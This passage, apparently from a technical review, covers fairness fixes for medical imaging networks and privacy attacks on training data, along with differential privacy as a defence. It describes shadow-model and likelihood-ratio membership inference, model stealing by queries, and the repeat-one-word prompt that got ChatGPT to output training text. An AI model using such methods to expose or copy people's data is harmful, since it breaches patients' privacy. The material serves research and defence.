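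The conflict is small when the groups have similar rates of illness. If 22 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other are ill, the false-alarm rates in the example are 5.6 and 5 per cent. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found that many models can meet three fairness requirements at once if people accept a small margin. The conflict is therefore most serious for diseases that are much more common in one group, such as those of old age. It hardly affects pedestrian detectors, because their false alarms can't be assigned to any group.

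### Better data

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data by repeating images from small groups until every group makes up an equal share of each batch. This gives the small groups more influence on the loss but adds no new information about them.

Collecting new images adds information. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, recommend measuring each group's error on images held back from training, collecting more images of the group with the highest error, retraining, and repeating. According to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), earlier researchers halved the gaps in miss rates by training on X-rays from three combined collections. The paper attributes this to the variety of patients, but the larger number of X-rays could also be the reason.

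Wrong labels need correcting too, because otherwise engineers who equalise the measured error rates may leave the true ones unequal. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports that an automatic program had labelled "no finding" and found that the label was right for only 64.1 per cent of them. The program was least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the networks also performed worst.

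### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over w: the largest of L₁(w), L₂(w), …, Lₖ(w)

Here Lᵢ(w) is the average loss on group i. The program starts by giving every group the same importance. After each batch, it raises the importance of the groups with high losses, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss, counting each group according to its importance.

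In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that group DRO fails if the network trains for too long. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. An ordinary network was 94.8 per cent accurate overall but 41.1 per cent accurate on the worst group. Group DRO also scored 41.1 per cent on that group. Both networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost no error left to correct. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3 per cent on the worst group and 91.8 per cent overall.

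This is a large gain for a loss of three points in overall accuracy. But the researchers knew in advance which shortcut the network would take, and they had a group label for every training image.

### Removing demographic information

A network that cannot tell a patient's age or race cannot use it as a shortcut. In adversarial removal, engineers train a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's hidden values. They train the first network to detect the disease while making those guesses fail:

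loss = disease loss − λ × loss of the group guesser

A larger λ removes more demographic information, but can also remove signs of disease related to it. Sometimes the demographic information is itself medically relevant, as a patient's sex is for breast cancer.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for group labels by distorting the chest X-rays used for training. They rotated, sheared and shrank the images and applied a fisheye effect, which made demographic traits harder to recognise. The gap in error rates fell by about 5 per cent between racial groups, 14 per cent between age groups and 22 per cent between the sexes, so most of each gap remained.

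### Changing only the last step

Retraining only a network's last layer may be enough. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that networks often learn the right features alongside the shortcut but give the shortcut too much weight. The method trains a network normally, then retrains only the last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label. For a pneumonia network that relies on age, this dataset would include equal numbers of old and young patients with and without pneumonia. Retraining the last layer took only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image networks.

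The method fails if the useful feature never reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard such features in earlier layers, and that using features from all layers improved accuracy for the worst group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with a different kind of classifier and reported smaller gaps between groups, both on familiar data and on data from another hospital. It also reports that some groups were too small for reliable measurements.

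The last option leaves the network unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff. In the earlier X-ray example, a cutoff of 50 per cent classified a young patient with a faint shadow and a 31 per cent risk as healthy. A cutoff of 30 per cent for young patients would flag her. But about 69 per cent of the young patients flagged because of such a shadow would be healthy, so a positive result would mean something different for young and old patients. Zhang and colleagues add that such cutoffs may not match clinical guidelines, which doctors base on the risk at which treatment is worthwhile.

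### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a correction made at one hospital still works elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The training methods included data balancing, group DRO and adversarial removal. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

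Ordinary networks had large gaps in miss rates between patient groups in Boston. For an enlarged heart, the miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap with little change in overall AUC.

Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. The researchers correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps in the other collections for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping. A correlation of 1 would mean that the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race, so in that case networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere.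 Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three others were positive but below 0.5.

A gap between groups can appear because new conditions raise the error rate more for one group than another. One network trained at Stanford classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

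Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a network that would stay fair elsewhere, using only data from the training hospital. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the network whose hidden values revealed least about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best.

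This is the best evidence so far for removing demographic information, because it covers many networks and several outside collections. The study's tiny p-values, one of them about 10⁻⁹³, add little to that evidence because they come from resampling the same 42 results 1,000 times, and many of those results share patients. The findings on race are weaker than those on age and sex, since only one outside collection recorded race.

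The corrected networks had another drawback. For the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so the same predicted probability was less accurate for some groups than for others. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that this conflict exists, and it appeared here in real networks.

### Levelling down

Suppose a network misses 30 of every 100 cancers in one group and 10 of every 100 in another. Engineers lower the cutoff for the first group until the network misses only 20, and decide that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. To make the rates equal, they could raise the second group's cutoff until the network misses 20 there too. Ten more people in the second group would go undiagnosed, and nobody in the first would benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this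 levelling down.

Correcting unequal error rates can make one group less safe even if nobody intends it. Fairness methods usually look for the most accurate network that satisfies the equality rule. Changing the answers the network is least sure of loses the least accuracy, since many of those are wrong anyway. The method therefore changes doubtful cases in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. Closing the gap only by raising the lower rate would mean changing answers that are more likely to be right. Reports that give only the size of the gap don't show whether one group's rate was lowered.

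Zhang and colleagues found an even worse result on chest X-rays when they tested three methods that add a penalty for unequal errors to the loss. As they increased the penalty, the gaps between ethnic groups eventually closed, but AUC fell and no measure of performance improved for any group without another getting worse. Methods meant to help the worst-served group generally avoided this damage, but none beat simple balancing.

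Zietlow and colleagues found the same problem in photographs of celebrities. Every existing fairness method they tested reduced accuracy even for the group that the network already served worst. They attribute this to the same near-perfect fit that made group DRO ineffective. A large network makes almost no errors on the training images for any group, so it already satisfies the equality rule there. The gap appears only on new images, so a penalty calculated on the training images cannot correct it, though it can make the network worse overall.

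Their own method generated new training images for whichever group was doing worst. With four groups and 160,000 photographs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. In another comparison, the method raised accuracy but found a smaller share of the positive cases, which in a hospital could mean more illnesses being missed.

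These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who closed gaps with little loss of performance, partly because they chose the best of thousands of networks. They also measured that loss mainly by AUC, which does not depend on any cutoff. A miss-rate gap can close at the same AUC because the network finds more illness in one group or because it finds less in the other, so their result does not rule out levelling down.

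### Equal rates or a minimum for everyone?

Mittelstadt and colleagues would set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal error rates. A hospital might require a network to find at least 90 per cent of cancers in every group. Making the network worse for anyone cannot help it meet this rule, so engineers have to improve the results of the groups below the minimum. This usually leads to more false alarms and more scans to check them. Zhang and colleagues similarly favour making the worst group's error as small as possible. They note that engineers can still equalise such a network's error rates by worsening its results for the other groups, whereas turning an equal but poor network into a good one is much harder.

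One argument for requiring equal rates, rather than a minimum rate for every group, is that it pushes companies to improve a detector for the group it serves worst. If a detector only had to find 80 per cent of every group, a company could sell one that found 99 per cent of adults and 80 per cent of children, and would have no reason to improve it for children. Under an equality rule, the company could not sell the detector until it worked as well for children as for adults. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this argument and compare such a rule to an Oregon county's decision to stop issuing all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry.

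A regulator can apply the pressure just as well by keeping the product off the market, without anyone having to make it miss more adults. Delay also harms people if the product would have saved lives, but degrading a network already in use harms patients without fixing anything. A minimum standard for miss rates therefore seems the better rule for deciding whether a network is safe to use, with the gap published alongside it as a warning.

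Limited capacity makes it harder to correct unequal error rates without making anyone less safe. If a hospital can scan only 100 patients a week, flagging more people from one group leaves fewer scans for the others. The hospital may then be able to help the worse-served group only by accepting some loss for the better-served one, and it has to decide how to share the scans.

### Using a person's group to protect them

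Separate cutoffs require data on each person's group when the system makes a decision. A hospital usually knows a patient's age and sex, and sometimes race. A car cannot identify a pedestrian as a child until it has detected her, which is too late to choose the cutoff. Its engineers could lower the cutoff for all small figures, but the car would then brake unnecessarily more often.

Treating people differently by race can also be illegal, even when the purpose is to help them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests. The Act does not cover diagnosis, but it shows that a mathematically justified remedy can be illegal. European data protection law prohibits the use of data on race and health, except in listed cases. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find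 and correct bias, under strict conditions.

The law does not always prevent levelling down either. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black residents. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down, while its status in EU law is less clear.

### Groups that are hard to measure

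A network can treat women and men equally, and old and young people equally, but still fail young women. Checking every combination is difficult because the groups soon contain too few patients. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, tested a method for removing demographic information and reported smaller gaps between eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. They used 34,809 X-rays, or about 4,350 per group on average. If 2 per cent of the X-rays in a group of that size showed a disease, the group's miss rate would be based on 87 cases and could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. Training is harder still, because Group DRO often treats each combination of group and diagnosis separately, and 14 yes-or-no findings produce 16,384 combinations for every demographic group.

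Many collections do not record which group each person belongs to. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026) lists the large medical image sets available for training. The largest, with 26.5 million eye images from Moorfields in London, records age but not sex or race, and several others with more than a million images record none of the three. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) estimates the missing labels from a smaller labelled set and trains with those probabilities. Its method beat ordinary group DRO by 1.3 points on the worst group of celebrity photographs. Other methods use no group labels and give more weight to images that the network gets wrong, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests two of these made the networks worse. Such methods may emphasise errors in the data, because mislabelled images are among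 those a network gets wrong.

Even a network that passes every test can become unfair as a hospital's patients and scanners change. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring results for each group, and noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such systems on outside data. Missed disease is the most important error to monitor and also the hardest. A follow-up scan soon reveals a false alarm, but a hospital learns of a missed disease only if the patient comes back. People with poor access to care are less likely to return, so a network could appear to miss the fewest cases in the groups it serves worst.

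## What can a network reveal about the people in its training data?

To check a network for unfair errors, engineers need records of people's age, race and health, which many people want to keep private. Hospitals usually remove names before sharing such records, but a network trained on them may still reveal whose records they were. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from a blood test whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who can show that a person's record helped to train the model learns that the person has cancer. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that such a disclosure can embarrass or shame patients. An employer or insurer could also use it against them. Street footage and phone records can similarly reveal that someone was at a clinic at a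 particular time.

People who fear disclosure may refuse to share their data, which also harms safety. Knolle and colleagues warn of a possible vicious cycle in which minority patients trust medical AI less, contribute fewer records, and get networks that work worse for them. They did not measure this effect.

An outsider may also be able to copy a network by querying it, then use the copy to find adversarial examples that work against the original.

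### Why networks memorise

Memorisation means that a network stores details of individual training examples in its weights. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that networks can fit more than 90 per cent of ImageNet's training labels even when researchers assign those labels at random. There is no pattern to learn in that case, so the network can only memorise. He measured the memorisation of a label by comparing networks trained with and without the example:

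memorisation = P(correct label, trained with it) − P(correct label, trained without it)

If networks label an unusual X-ray correctly in 95 per cent of training runs that include it and 20 per cent of runs that don't, its score is the difference, 0.75. A typical X-ray scores close to zero, because the network can learn its label from similar images.

Textbooks treat memorisation as a flaw that good training avoids, but Feldman argued that accuracy can require it:

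1. Many kinds of example are rare, such as an uncommon bird photographed from below, but together they make up a large share of real data.
2. In a training set of n examples, many rare kinds appear exactly once. If the other examples don't reveal the label, the network has to memorise it or guess.
3. If about one case in n is of that kind, memorising the label helps, because similar cases will turn up in use. If the kind is far rarer, it hardly helps at all.
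4. A single example does not show how rare its kind is, so a training method that keeps the useful labels has to memorise useless ones too.

Feldman calculated the effect of not fitting rare examples when the data has 50,000 kinds of example, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15 per cent, and a network that doesn't fit these one-of-a-kind examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

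*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet. About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. For 1,298 of the 50,000 test images, correct classification depended strongly on exactly one memorised training image. These results fit the theory, but the benefit of memorisation is modest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that proofs like Feldman's may not apply to more typical datasets. Feldman's argument also concerns labels, and a network can store the label of a rare X-ray without storing enough detail to reproduce the image.

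### Was this person's record used?

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is possible because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to do it without access to the weights:

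1. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data similar to the target's, using the same training method or cloud service. She knows which records went into each one.
2. She queries every shadow model with records from its training set and with other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
3. She trains an attack model to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. She queries the target with the person's record and gives the output to the attack model.

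One attack tries to identify which records were used to train a model. It was tested on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Half the candidate records were members of the training set. For a typical class of shopper, 94 per cent of the records that the attack identified as members were correct for Google's model, and 74 per cent for Amazon's. The attack found nearly all the members. It also worked on Texas hospital records, where more than 70 per cent of its identifications were correct for half of the 100 medical procedures, and on records of the places that phone users in Bangkok had visited.

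Many of these models were badly overfitted, meaning they performed much better on their training data than on new data. The location model was 100 per cent accurate on its training records and 66 per cent accurate on others. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that an attacker could do almost as well without shadow models, by guessing that any record with a low loss was in the training data.

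### Why the average success rate misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) showed that such attacks can look strong without reliably identifying anyone. On one CIFAR-10 network, the rule that labels low-loss images as training data was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where the rule should be most reliable, only 48 per cent had been used in training. A high loss is strong evidence that an image was not used, so the rule was good at recognising those images, but a low loss may just mean that the image is easy to classify.

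Their likelihood-ratio attack takes account of how difficult each record is. The attacker trains up to 256 shadow networks, half of them with the record and half without. She converts the confidence p that each network gives the correct label into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits one bell curve to the scores from each half. She then compares how well the two curves explain the target's score:

likelihood ratio = likelihood if trained with the record / likelihood if trained without it

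Suppose the target is 99 per cent confident about an image, which gives a score of 4.6. For an unusual image, the curves might centre on 6 for models trained with the image and 2 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target's score is then about 11 times as likely if the image was used in training. For an easy image, the curves might centre on 7 and 6.5. The same score is then only a third as likely if the image was used, which suggests that it was not.

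The table compares attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. "Caught" is the share of members identified when the attacker wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of non-members as members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, average accuracy | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-100, average accuracy | CIFAR-100, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-loss rule | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
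| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Attack on unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack on unusual images has the lowest average accuracy but identifies more training-set members than the two attacks above it. Average accuracy doesn't show this because an attack that guesses slightly better than chance about everyone can score the same as one that is nearly certain about a few people.

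As in screening for a rare disease, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong results, because members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might suspect. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, and an attack detects 10 per cent of members with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It correctly flags 100 people and wrongly flags 99, so about half of those flagged are members. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly flag 990 people, and only 9 per cent of those flagged would be members. In the attack on Google's shopping model, 94 per cent of those flagged were members when half the candidates were members. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, that figure would fall to about 14 per cent in this example.

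### Large language models

Some researchers reported that membership inference worked well on large language models, with an AUC of about 0.8. They did not know exactly which texts a model had been trained on, so for non-members they used texts written after its training ended. An attack could then succeed by recognising newer topics and wording, without detecting anything the model had memorised. When other researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the attacks often did hardly better than guessing.

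These weak attacks used no shadow models, so it was unclear whether stronger ones would succeed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Using 128 shadow models per attack, they reached an AUC of at most 0.699 on models trained for one pass through a normal amount of text, and only 0.553 on the largest model. Repeating the training text made the attacks more successful, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

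An attacker who can tell that a text was in a model's training data cannot necessarily recover the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that an attack rated most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. They gave the model the start of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For the training text that was easiest to recover, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of getting those 50 tokens.

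This is good evidence that leakage is slight for most text that a model processes once. But the models were small by current standards, and companies often train models further on smaller private datasets, sometimes in several passes. Both the smaller datasets and the repeated passes raised the risk.

### The patients behind the average

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 networks on random halves of the patients and calculated, for each record, how well an attacker could tell networks trained with it from those trained without it. They defined a patient's risk as that of their most exposed record. Across all records, the attack hardly beat guessing, but a small number of patients had an AUC close to 1.

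Larger networks exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with the largest. The largest network was also much better at diagnosis, which fits Feldman's theory. However, the two networks differed in design and earlier training as well as in size.

Unusual patients were the most exposed. Mammograms with findings that suggested cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the riskiest 1 per cent of records as in the whole collection, although the networks were trained only to estimate breast density. In emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid were more than twice as common among the riskiest records as overall, and Black patients were 31 per cent more common. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between groups that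 were not visible in the overall figures.

An attacker generally needs the patient's record to run the test, and someone who has a person's mammogram already knows a great deal about her. This makes many attacks less worrying, but in the emergency data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who had only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy risk, especially with de-identified data, but becomes serious when the details used, such as a unique diagnosis, identify one person.

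Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using only one existing model for comparison and no graphics processor. The AUC was 0.61 for one and 0.65 for the other. But the non-members came from a different hospital, so the attack may partly have detected the hospital instead of the individual records, much as the flawed language-model tests detected dates. The researchers reply that a real attacker would face the same mixture. That is a fair description of an attack, but the mixture still makes the result weaker evidence of memorisation.

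An attack can sometimes compromise privacy by identifying only a group of patients. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that detects which patient cohorts were in the training data for LORIS, a simple model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. A cohort may consist of patients from a single hospital or patients with a rare type of cancer.

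Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." This is the better view for deciding whether a network is safe to release, because a low average risk does not protect a patient whom an attacker can identify almost with certainty. The average still matters for judging how many people are at risk, and for most patients in these studies the risk was small. Caution is most needed when a large network is trained on a small group of patients who all have the same disease.

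### Recovering faces, text and pictures

Model inversion uses a network to reconstruct what a class looks like. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. They repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed a chosen person. Skilled crowd workers could use the resulting image to pick that person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy.

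This worked because each class was one person. The class "pneumonia" covers thousands of patients, so the same method would produce a generic image instead of any one patient's X-ray. Shokri and colleagues add that a model can reveal something about a person without leaking any data. If it has learned that a visible trait often accompanies a genetic disease, anybody can apply that fact to people who were never in the training set.

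Extraction recovers actual training examples. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and used membership inference to choose 1,800 that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, including 32 with contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output training text instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 of queries.

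Image generators can also reproduce training data. In 2023 Carlini's team took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data of the public generator Stable Diffusion and produced 500 pictures from each caption. Among these 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of only 109 training images. Because the team looked only for frequently repeated images, the result does not measure the risk for a photograph that appears once. Medical generators need separate tests because some scans are much easier to reproduce than others, whether or not they were in the training data. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) corrects for this difference and reports better detection of scans that were in the training data than earlier methods.

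### Copying the network itself

In model stealing, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy. The simplest target is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability p:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chooses the inputs and receives p, so each query gives her one linear equation. She can solve for the n weights and the constant b with n + 1 well-chosen queries. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy a model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in about 70 seconds.

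Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly, but an attacker may need only a rough imitation. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent 6,400 queries to a hosted network that classified handwritten digits, and trained their own network on its outputs. The hosted network misclassified 84 per cent of the adversarial examples they designed using the imitation. In 2024 another team led by Carlini recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20, but not the rest of their weights.

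### A missed diagnosis without an attacker

Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody tries to extract the training data. A patient whose old scans were used to train a network may later return to a hospital that uses it. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old records affect the new diagnosis. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient's later records, they compared the predictions of models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of models trained without them.

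Models trained on a patient's earlier records tended to predict that the patient's health had not changed. They missed new conditions more often than models trained without those records, but were more accurate for patients whose health was the same. In some cases, the earlier records changed a predicted probability by more than 70 percentage points, and the researchers detected effects on predictions for heart traces recorded more than 25 years later.

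The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers had selected data with many new conditions and tested the models without a doctor checking the results. In emergency records, the effect appeared in 2.25 per cent of later visits with a random forest, an older kind of model, but only 0.12 per cent with a deep network. The problem could still matter in national screening, where the same people return for decades. Germany's breast-screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves. Because hospitals remove names from training data, they cannot easily tell which returning patients are affected. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's data can influence training, almost eliminated the effect when the researchers applied it to all of a patient's records together instead of to each record separately.

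### What researchers cannot yet measure

For the largest language models, it is often unclear what counts as membership in the training data. Rando and colleagues point out that a model may know the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having been trained on the book. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have no reliable set of documents that the model was not trained on. Researchers test small networks by retraining them hundreds of times with and without one document, but nobody can afford to do this with the largest models.

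A person's measured privacy risk can change when other people's data are removed, even in small networks. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed from CIFAR-10 the 5,000 images most exposed to a membership-inference attack, then retrained. Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5 per cent of all training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If the remaining images' risk had not changed, it would have identified 0.1 per cent of them after retraining. It identified 0.6 per cent, because images that had seemed safe were now the unusual ones. A patient whose records pass a privacy audit could therefore become exposed after others withdraw theirs.

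As with robustness, a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is private. The likelihood-ratio attack identified members of the training set where earlier methods had found almost none. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence, because membership inference can take a single query that looks like ordinary use, and a hospital would probably never notice it.

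## What protects training data, and what does the protection cost?

Removing names from medical records does not protect patients well. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87.1 per cent of people in the 1990 US census (cited in Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*). Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a stronger protection that adds randomness to the computation itself.

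A survey method from 1965 works the same way. A researcher asks people whether they have taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken the drug says "yes" three quarters of the time and someone who hasn't says it a quarter of the time, so a single "yes" is weak evidence that the person has taken it. With thousands of answers, the researcher can still estimate how many people have taken the drug.

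### A limit on every attack

Let M be a training method that involves chance, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

In the survey, a "yes" is three times as likely from a drug user as from anyone else, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ allows for rare failures. A method that published one randomly chosen person's full record from a dataset of n people would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so researchers keep δ well below 1/n.

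A membership attack treats certain results as signs that a person's record was in the training data. If S is the set of those results, the definition becomes a limit on the attack:

share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and a negligible δ, ε = 1 allows an attack to catch at most 2.72 × 0.1, or 0.27 per cent of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the members an attack misses gives a second limit:

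share of members missed ≥ (1 − false-alarm rate − δ) / e^ε

For ε = 8, this guarantees only that the attack misses at least 0.03 per cent of members. These limits hold regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power, and later analysis of the released network cannot weaken them.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to train a deep network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out each training step:

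1. Draw a random batch from the N training records, including each one with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B records on average.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record separately. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a chosen limit C, by dividing it by its length over C.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by B.
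5. Use the result to move the weights a small step.

Suppose C = 1 and one record's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The program divides it by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays the same because its length, 0.5, is already below C. After clipping, no record can change the total by more than C, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size. A larger batch makes the noise less harmful, since the program adds the noise once and then divides the total by B.

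Each training step leaks a little more information about the data, so a separate program tracks the total. *DataGuard* (2026) describes the simplest rule, which is to add up the ε and δ of every step, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10. This overstates the leak because the noise from each step partly hides what the other steps reveal.

Modern accounting is tighter. For DP-SGD, the attacker's task is about as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. When the noise is large, after T steps

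μ ≈ (B/N) × √T / σ

One CIFAR-10 network was trained for 2,000 steps on batches of 16,384 from 50,000 images, with a noise multiplier of σ = 9.4. These settings give a Gaussian differential privacy (DP) parameter of μ ≈ 1.56. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated 1.57 by a more exact method in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. The network's developers had reported the privacy guarantee as ε = 8.

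### Why real attacks fall short of the limit

This is partly because ε alone describes Gaussian noise badly. The table shows the largest share of members any attack could identify at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The last column uses Gomez and colleagues' conversion from ε to μ, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Stated ε | Limit from ε alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
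| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 13.8% |

The likelihood-ratio attack caught 8.4 per cent of members on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. That figure is an average, and some people's risk can be far above it. The limit for ε = 8 is similar, at 7.8 per cent, but it caps the risk for each person.

Real attackers also know less than the guarantee assumes, since it covers someone who knows every record but one and watches every training step. Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured the leak to an attacker who sees only the finished network, by training 100 networks with a chosen record and 100 without it. For networks with a stated ε of 10, the attack's success matched an ε of 3.41 on handwritten digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When they chose starting weights that made the target record stand out, the figures rose to 6.48 and 4.96. This is a realistic danger because a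 firm that adapts someone else's pretrained network does not choose its starting weights.

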